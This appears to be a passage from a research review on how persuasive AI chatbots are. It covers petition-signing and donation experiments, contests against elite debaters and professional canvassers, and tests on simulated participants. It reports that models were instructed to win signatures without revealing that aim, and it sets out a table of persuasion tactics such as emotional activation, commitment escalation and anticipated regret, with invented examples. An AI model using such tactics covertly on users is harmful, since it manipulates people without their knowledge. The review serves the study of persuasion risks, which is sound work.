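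Participants chose between two versions of each of four everyday products, one with less packaging, before and after the conversations. Those who talked to a character chose between 0.40 and 0.61 more low-packaging products than those who had no conversation. The text chatbot's effect was almost exactly zero. None of the conversations changed how much of a study bonus people pledged to a climate cause or how willing they were to share climate information.

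The researchers regard the shopping task as stronger evidence than a stated intention, because participants had to apply what they had heard to a concrete choice. But nobody bought or received anything, and the two versions always had the same price, so the task left out the cost and inconvenience that often stop people from acting on good intentions. Even the group with no conversation chose 0.57 more low-packaging products the second time, perhaps because the survey had made its purpose obvious.

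About half the participants, 287 people, returned two months later. Only those assigned to the whale still chose clearly more low-packaging products than the group without a conversation (0.66 more). Some people had talked to their character again in August, so this isn't evidence that the effect of one conversation lasted two months. The whale also did not do detectably better than the other characters on average.

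In the follow-up two months later, people who had stated stronger intentions about water, energy, meat, transport and refillable products reported greener habits, even after the researchers took their earlier habits into account. For refillable products, each extra point of intention was associated with a habit score 0.31 points higher, on seven-point scales. The whale had raised this intention by 0.67 points right after the first conversation, which would mean a change of about 0.2 points in the habit if the link were causal. But people may just be consistent in how they describe themselves, and the researchers did not observe what anyone bought at home.

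### Simulated people are easier to persuade

Following real people for months is slow and expensive, so some researchers test persuasive messages on language models that play survey participants. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) tested how well this works by comparing three groups of about 1,200 each: real Americans, simulated people with the same traits as those Americans, and synthetic people with invented profiles. (The paper gives the total as 3,200, although the three groups add up to more.) Participants either read a statement about climate change and plastic or chatted with a bot about it.

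The real people's support for climate policies rose by only about 1.4 points out of 100 after a standard chat, compared with 5 points for the simulated people and 10 for the synthetic ones. Belief in climate change showed a similar pattern. After the researchers adjusted for starting views, the simulated people scored about 7.5 points higher than the real ones, and the synthetic people about 11 points higher.

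The synthetic people may also have favoured different messages from real people, which would be harder to correct than a constant exaggeration. The study used four persuasive strategies, such as moral appeals and concrete advice. The strategies that left synthetic people with the strongest views tended to leave real people with the weakest. With only four strategies, this could be chance. It still casts doubt on the method, because Doudkin and colleagues had chosen the strategies by testing a longer list on simulated people.

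These comparisons concern beliefs and policy support. Predicting behaviour with simulated people is probably even harder, because a simulated parent doesn't have to find a clinic or pay for a vaccine.

### Whether AI is especially weak at changing intentions

The gap between intentions and behaviour also occurs when humans do the persuading, so these studies do not show that it is a particular problem for AI. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, compared AI and human persuaders directly by pooling the results of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. Overall, AI was as persuasive as humans. But as Carrillo and colleagues report, it was comparatively weaker at changing what people intended to do than at changing their perceptions and attitudes.

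All of this evidence predates current models. Huang and Wang presented their results in May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT, so few of the experiments can have involved anything like it. They counted virtual assistants and robot journalists as AI. Even the three-country vaccine trial used GPT-4o, which came out a year later and which newer models have since overtaken. Huang and Wang's finding is a reason to measure intentions separately from attitudes, but it is a poor guide to how today's models compare with people.

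## When a short conversation led people to sign petitions and donate

Signing a petition is a fairer test of whether a short conversation changes behaviour than getting a child vaccinated, because people can sign within a minute of deciding to, with little time to forget or change their minds. A parent who decides on a vaccine still has to find an appointment, and weeks can pass before the child gets it. The largest test using petitions is a pair of experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues released in April 2026, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults.

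### How the petition experiments worked

The first experiment ran in September 2025 with 8,000 participants from Prolific, and the second in March 2026 with 9,950. The researchers preregistered both. They randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty, facial recognition, the voting system and the treatment of pigs. Participants first rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales.

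They then chatted with a current model, such as GPT-4.1, Grok 4 or (in the second experiment) Claude Opus 4.6. The model had instructions to get the participant to sign without revealing this aim. The conversations averaged 4.9 turns and about seven minutes. About a fifth of participants, the control group, had a neutral chat instead.

Afterwards the researchers asked everyone, including the control group, whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes could go to the petition's own page, where signing also meant agreeing to receive updates from the organisation. The researchers counted only completed signatures, so someone who said yes but then decided not to give a name and email address counted as not signing.

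### The effects on signing and giving

| Outcome in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues | Experiment | Effect of the persuasive chat |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | 1 | +12.8 pp |
| Signed the petition | 2 | +19.7 pp |
| Share of own bonus donated to the organisation | 1 | +4.9 pp |
| Clicks to raise money for the organisation | 1 | +2.3 clicks |
| Left the money with the organisation instead of switching charity | 1 | +11.3 pp |
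| Directed a 25p charity payment to the organisation | 2 | +6.1 pp |
| Support for the petition | 2 | +0.15 SD |
| Support for the organisation | 2 | +0.18 SD |

Faisal (2026), in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, reports that about 21% of people signed without the persuasive chat and 40% signed with it. The figures come from a review by the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body where most of the researchers work, and the gap between them matches the second experiment. On balance, the chat added 19 or 20 signers for every 100 people, and 60 still did not sign.

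Dropouts cannot explain a gap of this size. About 3% of participants in the second experiment left after random assignment. Suppose the rate was the same in both groups, everyone who left the persuasive chat would have refused to sign, and everyone who left the neutral chat would have signed. The effect would still be about 15 percentage points. The effect also remained when the researchers left out each petition in turn, and it was broadly similar across AI models.

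The effect on donations was smaller. In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of 50p, £1, £2 or £4 and could donate any part of it. The persuasive chat raised the average donation by 8p, or by 12p among people who received £2 or £4. Donation was the only outcome in either experiment for which people gave up their own money.

Participants could also raise money by clicking on the screen, at 3p a click for up to 100 clicks. The persuasive chat added 2.3 clicks, worth about 7p to the organisation. But much of this increase came from the petition on child poverty, and without that petition the effect was no longer statistically significant. The clicking task is therefore weak evidence that AI can get people to make an effort.

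At the end of the first experiment, participants could move the money they had raised to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. The persuasive chat made them 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it where it was. In the second experiment, they could direct 25p of the researchers' money to the petition's organisation, to GiveWell or to neither. Neither choice cost participants anything, so the results show which cause they favoured but are weak evidence of how much they would sacrifice for it.

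Signing rose more in the second experiment than in the first, but the persuasive strategies added in the second cannot explain all of the difference. Giving information about the issue, a strategy used in both experiments, raised signing by about 12 percentage points in the first and 16 in the second. The newer models may have contributed, as may the researchers' replacement of two petitions with others on subjects of wider public concern.

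Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed earlier randomised experiments on petition signing. The effects in their own study were comparable to those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messaging, and in many cases larger. This comparison gives only a rough sense of scale because the earlier experiments differed widely from one another.

### Eight ways to ask for a signature

In the second experiment, the researchers took eight strategies from the literature on persuasion and motivation and gave each to the model as instructions. The examples below are invented and use the petition on protecting trees.

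| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy or outrage with vivid images | Describing an old oak that a contractor fells in one morning |
| Implementation intentions | Get the person to plan when, where and how to act | "When this chat ends, open the page and sign before you put the kettle on." |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | "You sound like someone who follows through." |
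| Commitment escalation | Move from easy agreement to a firm promise | Asking if woods matter, then if they need defending, then for a pledge to sign |
| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine having done nothing | "How would you feel if that wood had gone by next spring?" |
| Issue information | Build a factual case about the problem | Explaining how much ancient woodland remains and what threatens it |
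| Impact information | Show what individual actions achieve | Describing a felling plan that a council dropped after a petition |
| Combined | Use any of the above, or none, as the conversation develops | Facts first, then a plan for signing |

All eight strategies increased petition signing. The combined strategy had the largest effect (+23.7 pp), followed by implementation intentions (+21.2 pp) and commitment escalation (+20.6 pp). Issue information had the smallest (+16.2 pp). Differences this large would be unlikely if all the strategies were equally effective (p = .002), but the smallest effect was still about two-thirds the size of the largest.

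The strategies differed far more in their effects on attitudes. Increases in support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 SD, and some strategies had no detectable effect. Issue information had the largest effect or close to it. Similarly, in the first experiment, issue information raised support by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200, yet the two increased signing by almost the same amount (about 12 and 13 pp).

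The models seem to have followed their instructions to use different strategies, so similar conversations probably don't explain why signing varied so little. After the chat, participants rated how strongly they had experienced what each strategy was meant to produce, such as strong emotion or a concrete plan. Most strategies scored highest on their own target, and the combined one scored high on nearly all of them.

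Conversations built on facts about the issue gained 16 extra signatures per 100 people, so Hackenburg and colleagues go too far when they conclude that information drives attitude change but not behavioural change. These conversations were no better than other approaches at getting signatures, and probably slightly worse. A campaign that chose its chatbot by how much it changed opinions could therefore pick the version that gains the fewest signatures, though it would still gain many.

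### The missing correlation

If the conversations led people to sign by changing their attitudes, the versions that changed attitudes most should also have gained the most signatures. The researchers tested this by treating each version as one data point. The first experiment had 15 versions (five models, each with three kinds of instructions), and the second had eight, one for each strategy.

A correlation (*r*) runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two quantities have no straight-line relationship. The correlation between the effects on support for the petition and the effects on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. Neither is distinguishable from zero.

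But 15 data points, let alone eight, cannot pin down a correlation. Fisher's method gives an approximate 95% confidence interval by first converting *r* into a quantity called *z*, whose standard error (its typical chance variation) depends only on the number of data points, *n*:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

standard error of z ≈ 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

For the first experiment, *z* is about 0.05 and the standard error is 1 ÷ √12, or about 0.29. The interval for *z* is therefore:

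0.05 ± 1.96 × 0.29 ≈ −0.52 to 0.62

Converting these limits back gives a range for *r* of about −0.47 to 0.55. The same steps for the eight strategies give about −0.60 to 0.79. Pooling the two results, assuming they estimate the same correlation, narrows the range only to about −0.37 to 0.51.

The true correlation could therefore be as high as 0.5. In that case, differences in how much the versions changed attitudes would account for a quarter of the variation in how many signatures they gained. A moderate negative correlation is also possible. Hackenburg and colleagues report "no evidence of a correlation" in their abstract, which fits these ranges. But in a heading they call the two effects "uncorrelated", which the data can't establish. The AI Security Institute made a weaker claim in a later review. According to Faisal's account of it, the approaches that changed opinions most were not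 always the ones that changed actions most.

Chance also makes the individual data points imprecise. Each version in the first experiment had only about 430 participants. If a third of them signed, chance would typically shift the measured rate by about 2 percentage points in either direction. This noise brings the measured correlation closer to zero even when the underlying effects are related.

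Participants' reports of how much they had learned provide better evidence that the two effects have different sources. Across the 15 versions, average self-reported learning correlated strongly with the effect on attitudes (r = 0.87) but not with the effect on signing (r = −0.15). The 95% confidence intervals, calculated by Fisher's method, are about 0.65 to 0.96 and −0.62 to 0.39, so they do not overlap. The same analysis, preregistered for the second experiment, gave almost identical correlations of 0.85 and −0.16, although the intervals are much wider because there were only eight data points.

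People who have just changed their minds may see the conversation as more informative in hindsight, so the feeling of learning could partly result from persuasion. That would help explain why this feeling is closely linked to attitudes, but not why chats that people found more informative didn't lead to more signatures.

None of these correlations describes individuals. For example, suppose two versions of a chat are each tried on 100 people. The first changes ten people's minds, and all ten sign, as do ten existing supporters prompted by the chat. The second changes 20 people's minds, and all 20 sign, but it has no effect on existing supporters. The second changes twice as many minds, but both gain 20 signatures. Comparing the two versions would suggest that changing minds is irrelevant to signing, even though everyone who changed their mind signed.

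### Persuasion and mobilisation

Hackenburg and colleagues explain the mismatch by distinguishing mobilisation from persuasion, narrowly defined as changing the minds of people who do not yet agree. In a further analysis, they separated prior supporters, who had scored above 5 on the seven-point scale before the chat, from everyone else. Attitudes changed mostly among the non-supporters, while signing increased mostly among the prior supporters.

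To sign, a non-supporter has to come to support the cause and then act on it, and seven minutes may be enough for only the first step. Supporters already favoured the cause but may have lacked an occasion to act or a definite plan, and more facts would not supply either. The vaccine chatbot in China probably worked in a similar way.

This would also explain the missing correlation. A version that supplies facts well would raise the average attitude by changing the views of people who are unlikely to sign, while a version that prompts action well would gain signatures from people whose ratings were already high. In a study that records only attitudes, a supporter who signs because of the chat would appear unaffected.

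The researchers checked whether the pattern arose because supporters' attitudes were already near the top of the scale and could hardly rise, and found that this did not explain it. They describe the analysis as exploratory, so it carries less weight than the main effects on signing. "Non-supporter" also covers a wide range of views, including people who scored 5 and were mildly in favour, so the split does not show how opponents in particular responded.

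If the explanation is right, a campaign using a chatbot to win over undecided people would have to supply evidence, and it might change their views without changing what they do. A campaign that already has public opinion on its side could have the chatbot skip the argument and concentrate on getting supporters to act. Hackenburg and colleagues regard people who agree but have not yet acted as arguably the greater concern for political influence.

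### Paid attention, small acts and the wish to please

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and in these experiments the researchers had paid for that attention. Hackenburg and colleagues largely agree. Since all eight strategies worked about equally well, they suggest that the main obstacle may be getting people into the conversation. The everyday chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested for eight weeks ran into this obstacle.

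The acts were also small. The petition was one click away, and signing it took a minute and meant getting some email later. The researchers leave open whether the effects would extend to vaccination, news habits or diet, and the three-minute chats about the HPV vaccine had no detectable effect on vaccination. But much political campaigning asks only for a signature or a small donation, and the experiments closely resemble that kind of campaigning.

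Perhaps people signed to please the researchers. A participant who spends seven minutes with a chatbot that favours a petition, and is then invited to sign it, can guess which response the researchers are looking for. Telling the model to hide its aim would not have prevented this, because the aim must often have been obvious.

However, the easiest way for participants to please the researchers was to move the slider that recorded their attitude. If the wish to please explained the results, attitude ratings should have risen at least as reliably as signatures. Yet some strategies raised signing by 16 pp or more with no detectable effect on ratings. Participants also had to give their names and email addresses to an outside organisation, which is a lot to do just to please a researcher. The wish to please probably contributed something, perhaps more to the free choice between charities than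 to the signatures. Signatures given out of politeness still count towards the petition, but it is unclear whether people would be as obliging to a campaign's chatbot as they were to one in a university study.

### Whether simply asking would have been enough

The control group received the same offer to sign after spending a few minutes talking about something like recycling. The persuasive chatbot instead introduced the issue, gave reasons, kept the person thinking about the cause and asked them to sign. The experiments measure the combined effect of these differences, so they do not show what the arguments contributed, or whether a chatbot that only mentioned the petition and asked politely would have done nearly as well.

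This is a serious possibility because strategies as different as stirring up outrage and planning the moment of signing all produced similar gains, as would happen if most of the effect came from something they had in common. The weakest strategy added 16.2 pp and the average was 19.7 pp, so shared features, such as the subject and the request, could account for about four-fifths of the average effect.

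In the public-policy study by Akbulut and colleagues, people who had only read the one-sided cards accepted a similar offer to sign less often than people who had talked to the model. Being reminded of the subject and reading some arguments therefore had less effect than a conversation. The model's task was to win people over to a view on the policy, not to collect signatures, which suggests that a conversation can lead people to sign without the model asking them to.

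In that study, however, the petition always matched the view the participant held at the end, and the researchers counted signatures only for the side the model had argued. If the model changed someone's mind, that person would therefore see a petition that counted instead of one that didn't. The extra signatures could have come largely from changed minds, so they are weak evidence of mobilisation. Participants also gave no names, and the organisations supposedly behind the petitions did not exist.

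The other comparison comes from a fundraising contest reported by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which professional canvassers and AI each asked people in text chats to donate from a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the share of the bonus donated by 6.6 percentage points and the AI increased it by 21.3. Both asked for money, so a request alone cannot explain the difference between them. The request could still explain much of the canvassers' effect, and people may be more easily moved by a simple request to sign a petition than by one to give money. To separate the effect of the request from that of the argument, an experiment would need a third group, whose chatbot names the petition and asks for a signature without arguing for it.

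## How language models compare with human experts

Campaigns can already hire people to change minds. If trained people are better at this than AI, AI mainly makes persuasion cheaper, but if AI is better, campaigns can get more effective persuasion than they could previously buy.

### Rough parity in studies up to 2025

Until 2025, researchers mostly found that language models and people were about equally persuasive. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so these results are out of date.

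Many early studies compared models with amateurs. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that messages from a model changed Americans' support for policies such as an assault weapon ban about as much as messages from laypeople did. Both effects were small. The researchers thought experts might still write more persuasive messages than the models, "at least at present".

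Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues had already tested this in late 2023 for *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025). Eight US political consultants and GPT-4 wrote messages of under 200 words for and against three positions: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. The 4,955 participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans, read one message on each subject or, in the control group, none.

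GPT-4's messages were more persuasive than the consultants' by 3.0 pp when they argued for the positions and by 2.4 pp when they argued against them. But on each issue, the advantage was detectable only for right-leaning messages. GPT-4 led by 4.1 pp in arguing that elections are rigged, by 3.4 pp in favour of deportations and by 6.3 pp against vaccine mandates.

All eight consultants were Democrats. Their right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones, so the consultants probably didn't just put in less effort, but they may have been worse at arguing for things they did not believe. Hackenburg and colleagues add that consultants often work in groups, over weeks or months, and may rarely write in this format. The consultants' 18 messages are also a small sample of professional work. The experiment showed that GPT-4 could compete with experts at one unfamiliar task.

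*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference in persuasiveness between models and humans was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). The results varied widely, and the researchers estimated that about 76% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance.

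Hölbling and colleagues could not establish what those differences were. The type of model, the subject and the format (single message or conversation) each made no detectable difference when analysed separately. Together, the three factors seemed to explain 82% of the real variation, but this combined analysis estimated six quantities from only 12 results. It also implied that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may have fitted noise.

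The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model it covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 results came from single messages. Two measured how effective readers thought a message was, not its actual effect. The average of 0.02 therefore combines results from old models and dissimilar tests, and does not show how a current model would do in a live conversation compared with a well-prepared human.

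### A contest with debaters and canvassers

The most demanding test so far is a set of four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations. The first three measured attitudes towards ten UK policy positions, and the fourth measured donations.

These experiments used the standard design, with random assignment and a neutral chat as the control, but some participants talked to a human persuader instead of an AI. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AI persuaders were leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to persuade by providing information.

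The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey-takers to professionals:

| Human persuaders in the contest by Hackenburg and colleagues | Preparation and pay | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople: 132 people from Prolific | No selection for skill | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners: 87 laypeople who did best in a four-round online persuasion contest | Practice in the tournament itself; tiered cash prizes | 5.6 pp |
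| Elite debaters: 56 people who had debated at world championship level | Chose and researched their issues; about five practice conversations; £1,000 bonuses on offer | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers: 19 people from a UK fundraising firm | Received the issues seven days ahead; £140 an hour, plus the same prizes as the tournament winners | 5.9 pp |

Elite debaters did 3.6 pp better than random laypeople but 4.6 pp worse than the AI. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career, yet canvassers did no better than the tournament winners. The canvassers still changed people's attitudes by 6.9 pp compared with the neutral chat.

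An average can hide a few exceptional individuals, so the researchers also estimated how much persuaders of the same type differed from one another. They found little variation. Among the debaters, they could detect no differences beyond chance, so they substituted the typical spread across all types of persuader, a standard deviation of 0.7 pp. With that spread, a debater as persuasive as the AI would be more than six standard deviations above the average debater:

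4.6 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 6.6

Nobody in the contest was that good, but such a person could exist elsewhere. The contest had only 56 debaters, and each held only about 18 conversations, too few to measure one person's ability precisely.

Differences in who dropped out do not seem to explain the AI's lead. Between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants dropped out after meeting their partner, and in the first two experiments fewer people left the AI and control groups than the human groups. The lead remained under pessimistic assumptions about the people who left. It also held in participants' first sessions, before they had any practice, and in 45 of 49 subgroups.

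### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 elite debaters a coaching tool to help them close the gap with the AI. The debaters could use it to practise against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. Until then, they had received no feedback on how persuasive they were.

The AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 percentage points. Its lead over uncoached debaters was 4.6 points in the main analysis, but 6.0 points when the researchers compared them only with AI conversations from the same experiment. The lead was therefore 0.5 to 1.9 points smaller against coached debaters, depending on the comparison, and some of that difference may reflect which debaters took part in the second experiment rather than the coaching.

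Coaching could do little about one obvious difference. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. A coached debater's message averaged 59 words and took 110 seconds. At that rate, a debater would need about nine minutes to write one message as long as the AI's:

(294 ÷ 59) × 110 seconds ≈ 548 seconds

The researchers therefore made some of the AI persuaders write shorter messages and wait before sending them. They aimed for the uncoached debaters' averages of 51 words and 92 seconds. Imposing the delay was easy, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers set a new target each day:

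new target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average length, *p* is the share of the planned conversations already completed, and *M* is the AI's average length so far. If *E* is 51 words and the AI has averaged 61 over the first 40% of conversations, the new target is (51 − 0.4 × 61) ÷ 0.6, or about 44 words, which would bring the final average down to 51. The AI actually finished with an average of 55 words and 92 seconds.

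With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 pp). Comparisons of this size typically have a margin of error of one or two points, so the true difference may not be exactly zero, but the limits clearly removed most of the advantage.

This result shows that the AI needed faster replies, longer messages, or both to beat the coached debaters. It does not show which, because the researchers changed speed and length together. Long waits or short messages alone could weaken a conversation. Separating these effects would require one group of AI persuaders with only the delay and another with only the word limit.

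The result also doesn't show what the extra words contributed, because they included more explanation and more direct answers to what people had said, as well as more factual claims. Participants rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and said they learned less from it. Both ratings fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by 6 or 7. This pattern fits the idea that information made the difference, but people may also rate arguments lower because the conversation convinced them less.

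It is also unclear whether a human could match the AI by writing as much. No debater in the experiment could send 294 good words at once. A person with a team of researchers and typists might match the AI, or might just write more words with weaker content.

The source of the AI's advantage may hardly matter to campaigns, though. They have no reason to slow their chatbots down, and even the restricted AI did as well as coached, world-class debaters.

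### Raising money for Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of attitudes, and the humans knew the subject well. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. As before, the humans earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes. The researchers compared them with Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments. After a text chat with a median length of ten minutes, each of the 2,888 participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

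The AI increased donations by 21.3 pp of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6 pp, a difference of 14.7 pp (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). People who talked to the AI were 6.0 pp more likely to give anything, and those who gave donated 12.9 pp more of the bonus.

The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain than the AI's lead, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 percentage points. If their effect was near the top of that range, the AI was about twice as effective.

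The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, using concrete facts about the charity's results. Every AI conversation used these instructions, and no version of the AI told moving stories or simply asked for money instead, so the experiment cannot show whether the facts produced the donations. In the petition experiments, eight very different strategies all produced large gains, so another approach might have worked about as well here.

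Participants' ratings of the conversations suggest other possible explanations. They rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about. The largest difference was in helping people make a concrete plan to give (15.0 points), followed by drawing them into a commitment (12.6 points). Information about the effect of donations came third, at 10.3 points, even though it was the only technique in the AI's instructions. Participants also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. As in the earlier donation studies, people gave these ratings after donating, so the ratings do not establish the cause either.

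### Donation appeals of equal length

If speed and length were AI's only advantages, a strict length limit should remove its lead. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared donation appeals written by GPT-4.5 with appeals written by people, all in the form of social media posts of up to 280 characters.

In the first of two experiments, the human writers were 16 students with academic training in behavioural science. In the second, they were 164 ordinary Americans, and the writers of the ten most successful posts each won $10. Participants saw six posts for six cancer charities on one page and could divide a bonus of $0.10 between the charities and themselves.

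| Experiment by Caffier and colleagues | Participants | Share of bonus per AI post | Share of bonus per human post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: trained students | 658 | 14.2% | 12.7% |
| 2: laypeople with a prize to win | 642 | 13.3% | 10.5% |

The AI's posts earned more in both experiments, although the difference was less than a third of a cent per post. In the first experiment they were slightly shorter than the students' posts (36 words on average, compared with 39). The earlier GPT-4 messages were about as long as the consultants'. Models can therefore have a small advantage without writing more, at least over students and laypeople. But Caffier and colleagues did not test professional fundraisers, who might have written better posts.

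This result is also narrower than the one for donations to Save the Children, because participants saw human and AI posts side by side and split one small budget among the charities and themselves. A better post could therefore attract a larger share of the donations without increasing the total. The experiments show which appeals attracted more of the money, but not whether a charity would raise more than before if all its rivals used AI too.

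### Persuading without working out what the listener thinks

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested whether AI needs to find out what people want before trying to persuade them, as good salespeople are supposed to do. *Theory of mind* is the ability to understand other people's behaviour in terms of what they know, believe and want. Planning with it means using that understanding to decide what to say next.

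The researchers designed a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. In one round, the proposals affected the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knew all the effects, but the target knew only some. The target would prefer the persuader's proposal if it learned two particular facts, but a different one if it learned everything, so a persuader who revealed too much would lose.

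In some games, the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted, while in others the persuader had to ask. The persuaders were either laypeople or OpenAI's o3 model.

| Target in the experiments by Moore and colleagues | Hidden: o3 succeeded | Hidden: people succeeded | Visible: o3 succeeded | Visible: people succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bot that reasoned only from the facts | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
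| People playing assigned roles | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 did badly when it had to find out what the target knew and wanted. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts. With human targets, the same habit did no harm. When the information was hidden, o3 asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game in the role-playing experiment and 0.6 in the one with real preferences, yet it succeeded at least as often as the human persuaders. (Its leads in those hidden games could be due to chance.)

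Human targets made persuasion easier by volunteering information. They also sometimes chose the persuader's proposal when it was as good for them as their own first choice, whereas the bot always kept its first choice. So o3's success does not mean that it tricked people into choosing against their interests.

The experiments with human targets were small, and the 94% comes from only 18 games. Moore and colleagues excluded more than half the games, mostly because the target's first choice did not match the preferences in the game. The poor result against the bot may also reflect difficulty planning several steps ahead rather than a specific weakness in understanding minds.

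In the contest with experts, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions and listening than on facts in 71% of the human conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues report that these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and that the AI was 6.0 percentage points more persuasive than they were. The persuaders chose their own approach, so those who relied less on facts may have differed in other ways. Still, skill at reading people seems to have helped less than one might expect in a short text chat with a stranger.

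### Debates before an audience

AI had no such lead in formal debates. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, took part in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns, with one side arguing for a motion and the other against it. Five people who did not know which side was the AI chose the winner.

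The model won 256 of the 500 individual verdicts (51.2%), which is indistinguishable from an even split. Its average score placed it sixth among the 21 debaters. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans for presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about the same for convincingness, evidence and originality.

The model's age may explain some of the difference from the later contest, but the two also measured different outcomes. A debater tries to look better than an opponent in front of people who hear both sides. In the contest with canvassers and debaters, the persuader talked directly to the person they were trying to persuade, and nobody argued the other side. Marta might judge that the speaker who wanted to close the school road won a public debate, yet still oppose the plan because she needs to drive to work. Or an argument that an opponent would have rebutted might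 persuade her in a private chat.

Belluzzo and colleagues found that raters' own opinions tended to move towards the side they had chosen as the winner, whether that side was human or AI. This doesn't show that winning a debate causes persuasion, because people may also choose a winner because its arguments changed their mind.

The difference in outcomes also affects how to interpret the elite debaters' defeat. Competitive debating rewards people for impressing judges and answering opponents, which trains them to argue well but only partly prepares them to change someone's mind in a chat.

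### Where human experts might still do better

The contest took place in text, which was not the usual medium for most of the experts. Canvassers normally meet people face to face and debaters speak aloud, so they lost any advantage they gain from voice, facial expression or physical presence. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people might be more persuasive in person, but cite two studies that give reason for doubt. In one, political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. In the other, skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Neither study compared humans with AI, so it remains unclear whether experts would compare better with AI in person.

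The chat software may also have held the humans back. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out text written by AI, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker who texts voters for a living could have a file of prepared answers. If the AI won because it could send more material faster, prepared answers might narrow its lead.

All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, so the experiments do not show that AI would beat a friend or family doctor, who starts with a relationship that a chatbot lacks. The researchers had also paid for participants' attention, which a canvasser normally has to win. Salespeople, negotiators and politicians, whom the researchers did not test, may be more persuasive than debaters or canvassers.

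Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, concludes that AI beats professionals at persuasion in the laboratory but probably not yet in the world. Linch counts building relationships and capturing attention as parts of persuasion, and distinguishes the typical professional from the best humans at a particular kind of persuasion, such as Henry Kissinger in diplomacy. The contest supports the claim about the laboratory, at least for text chats. It provides little evidence about persuasion in the world, because the researchers supplied the audience and each conversation was a single short meeting.

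*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* compared AI with campaign advertisements, which professionals had time to prepare in a format they know. This avoids some of the problems of testing experts in an unfamiliar medium. The study had 19,145 participants and found that newer models were more persuasive than the advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive. But an advertisement cannot answer a viewer's objections, so the comparison does not separate the persuader's skill from the advantages of a conversation.

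## Effortful thinking and how it has been tested with AI

One explanation for why chatbots are persuasive is that a conversation, unlike an advertisement, requires people to reply, and replying makes them think harder about the arguments. Psychologists call this *elaboration*. It includes weighing the reasons in a message, asking questions about them and coming up with counterarguments. The main theory about it is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. In this model, thinking harder can make people easier or harder to persuade, depending on the arguments.

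### The elaboration likelihood model

Petty and Cacioppo proposed that how hard people think about a message depends on their motivation and their ability. People are more motivated when the subject affects them personally, or when they have a high *need for cognition*, meaning that they enjoy thinking hard. Ability depends on what people already know, how much time they have and whether anything distracts them. Marta cares about the road outside her children's school, but if she is cooking dinner while she chats, she may not take in much of the argument.

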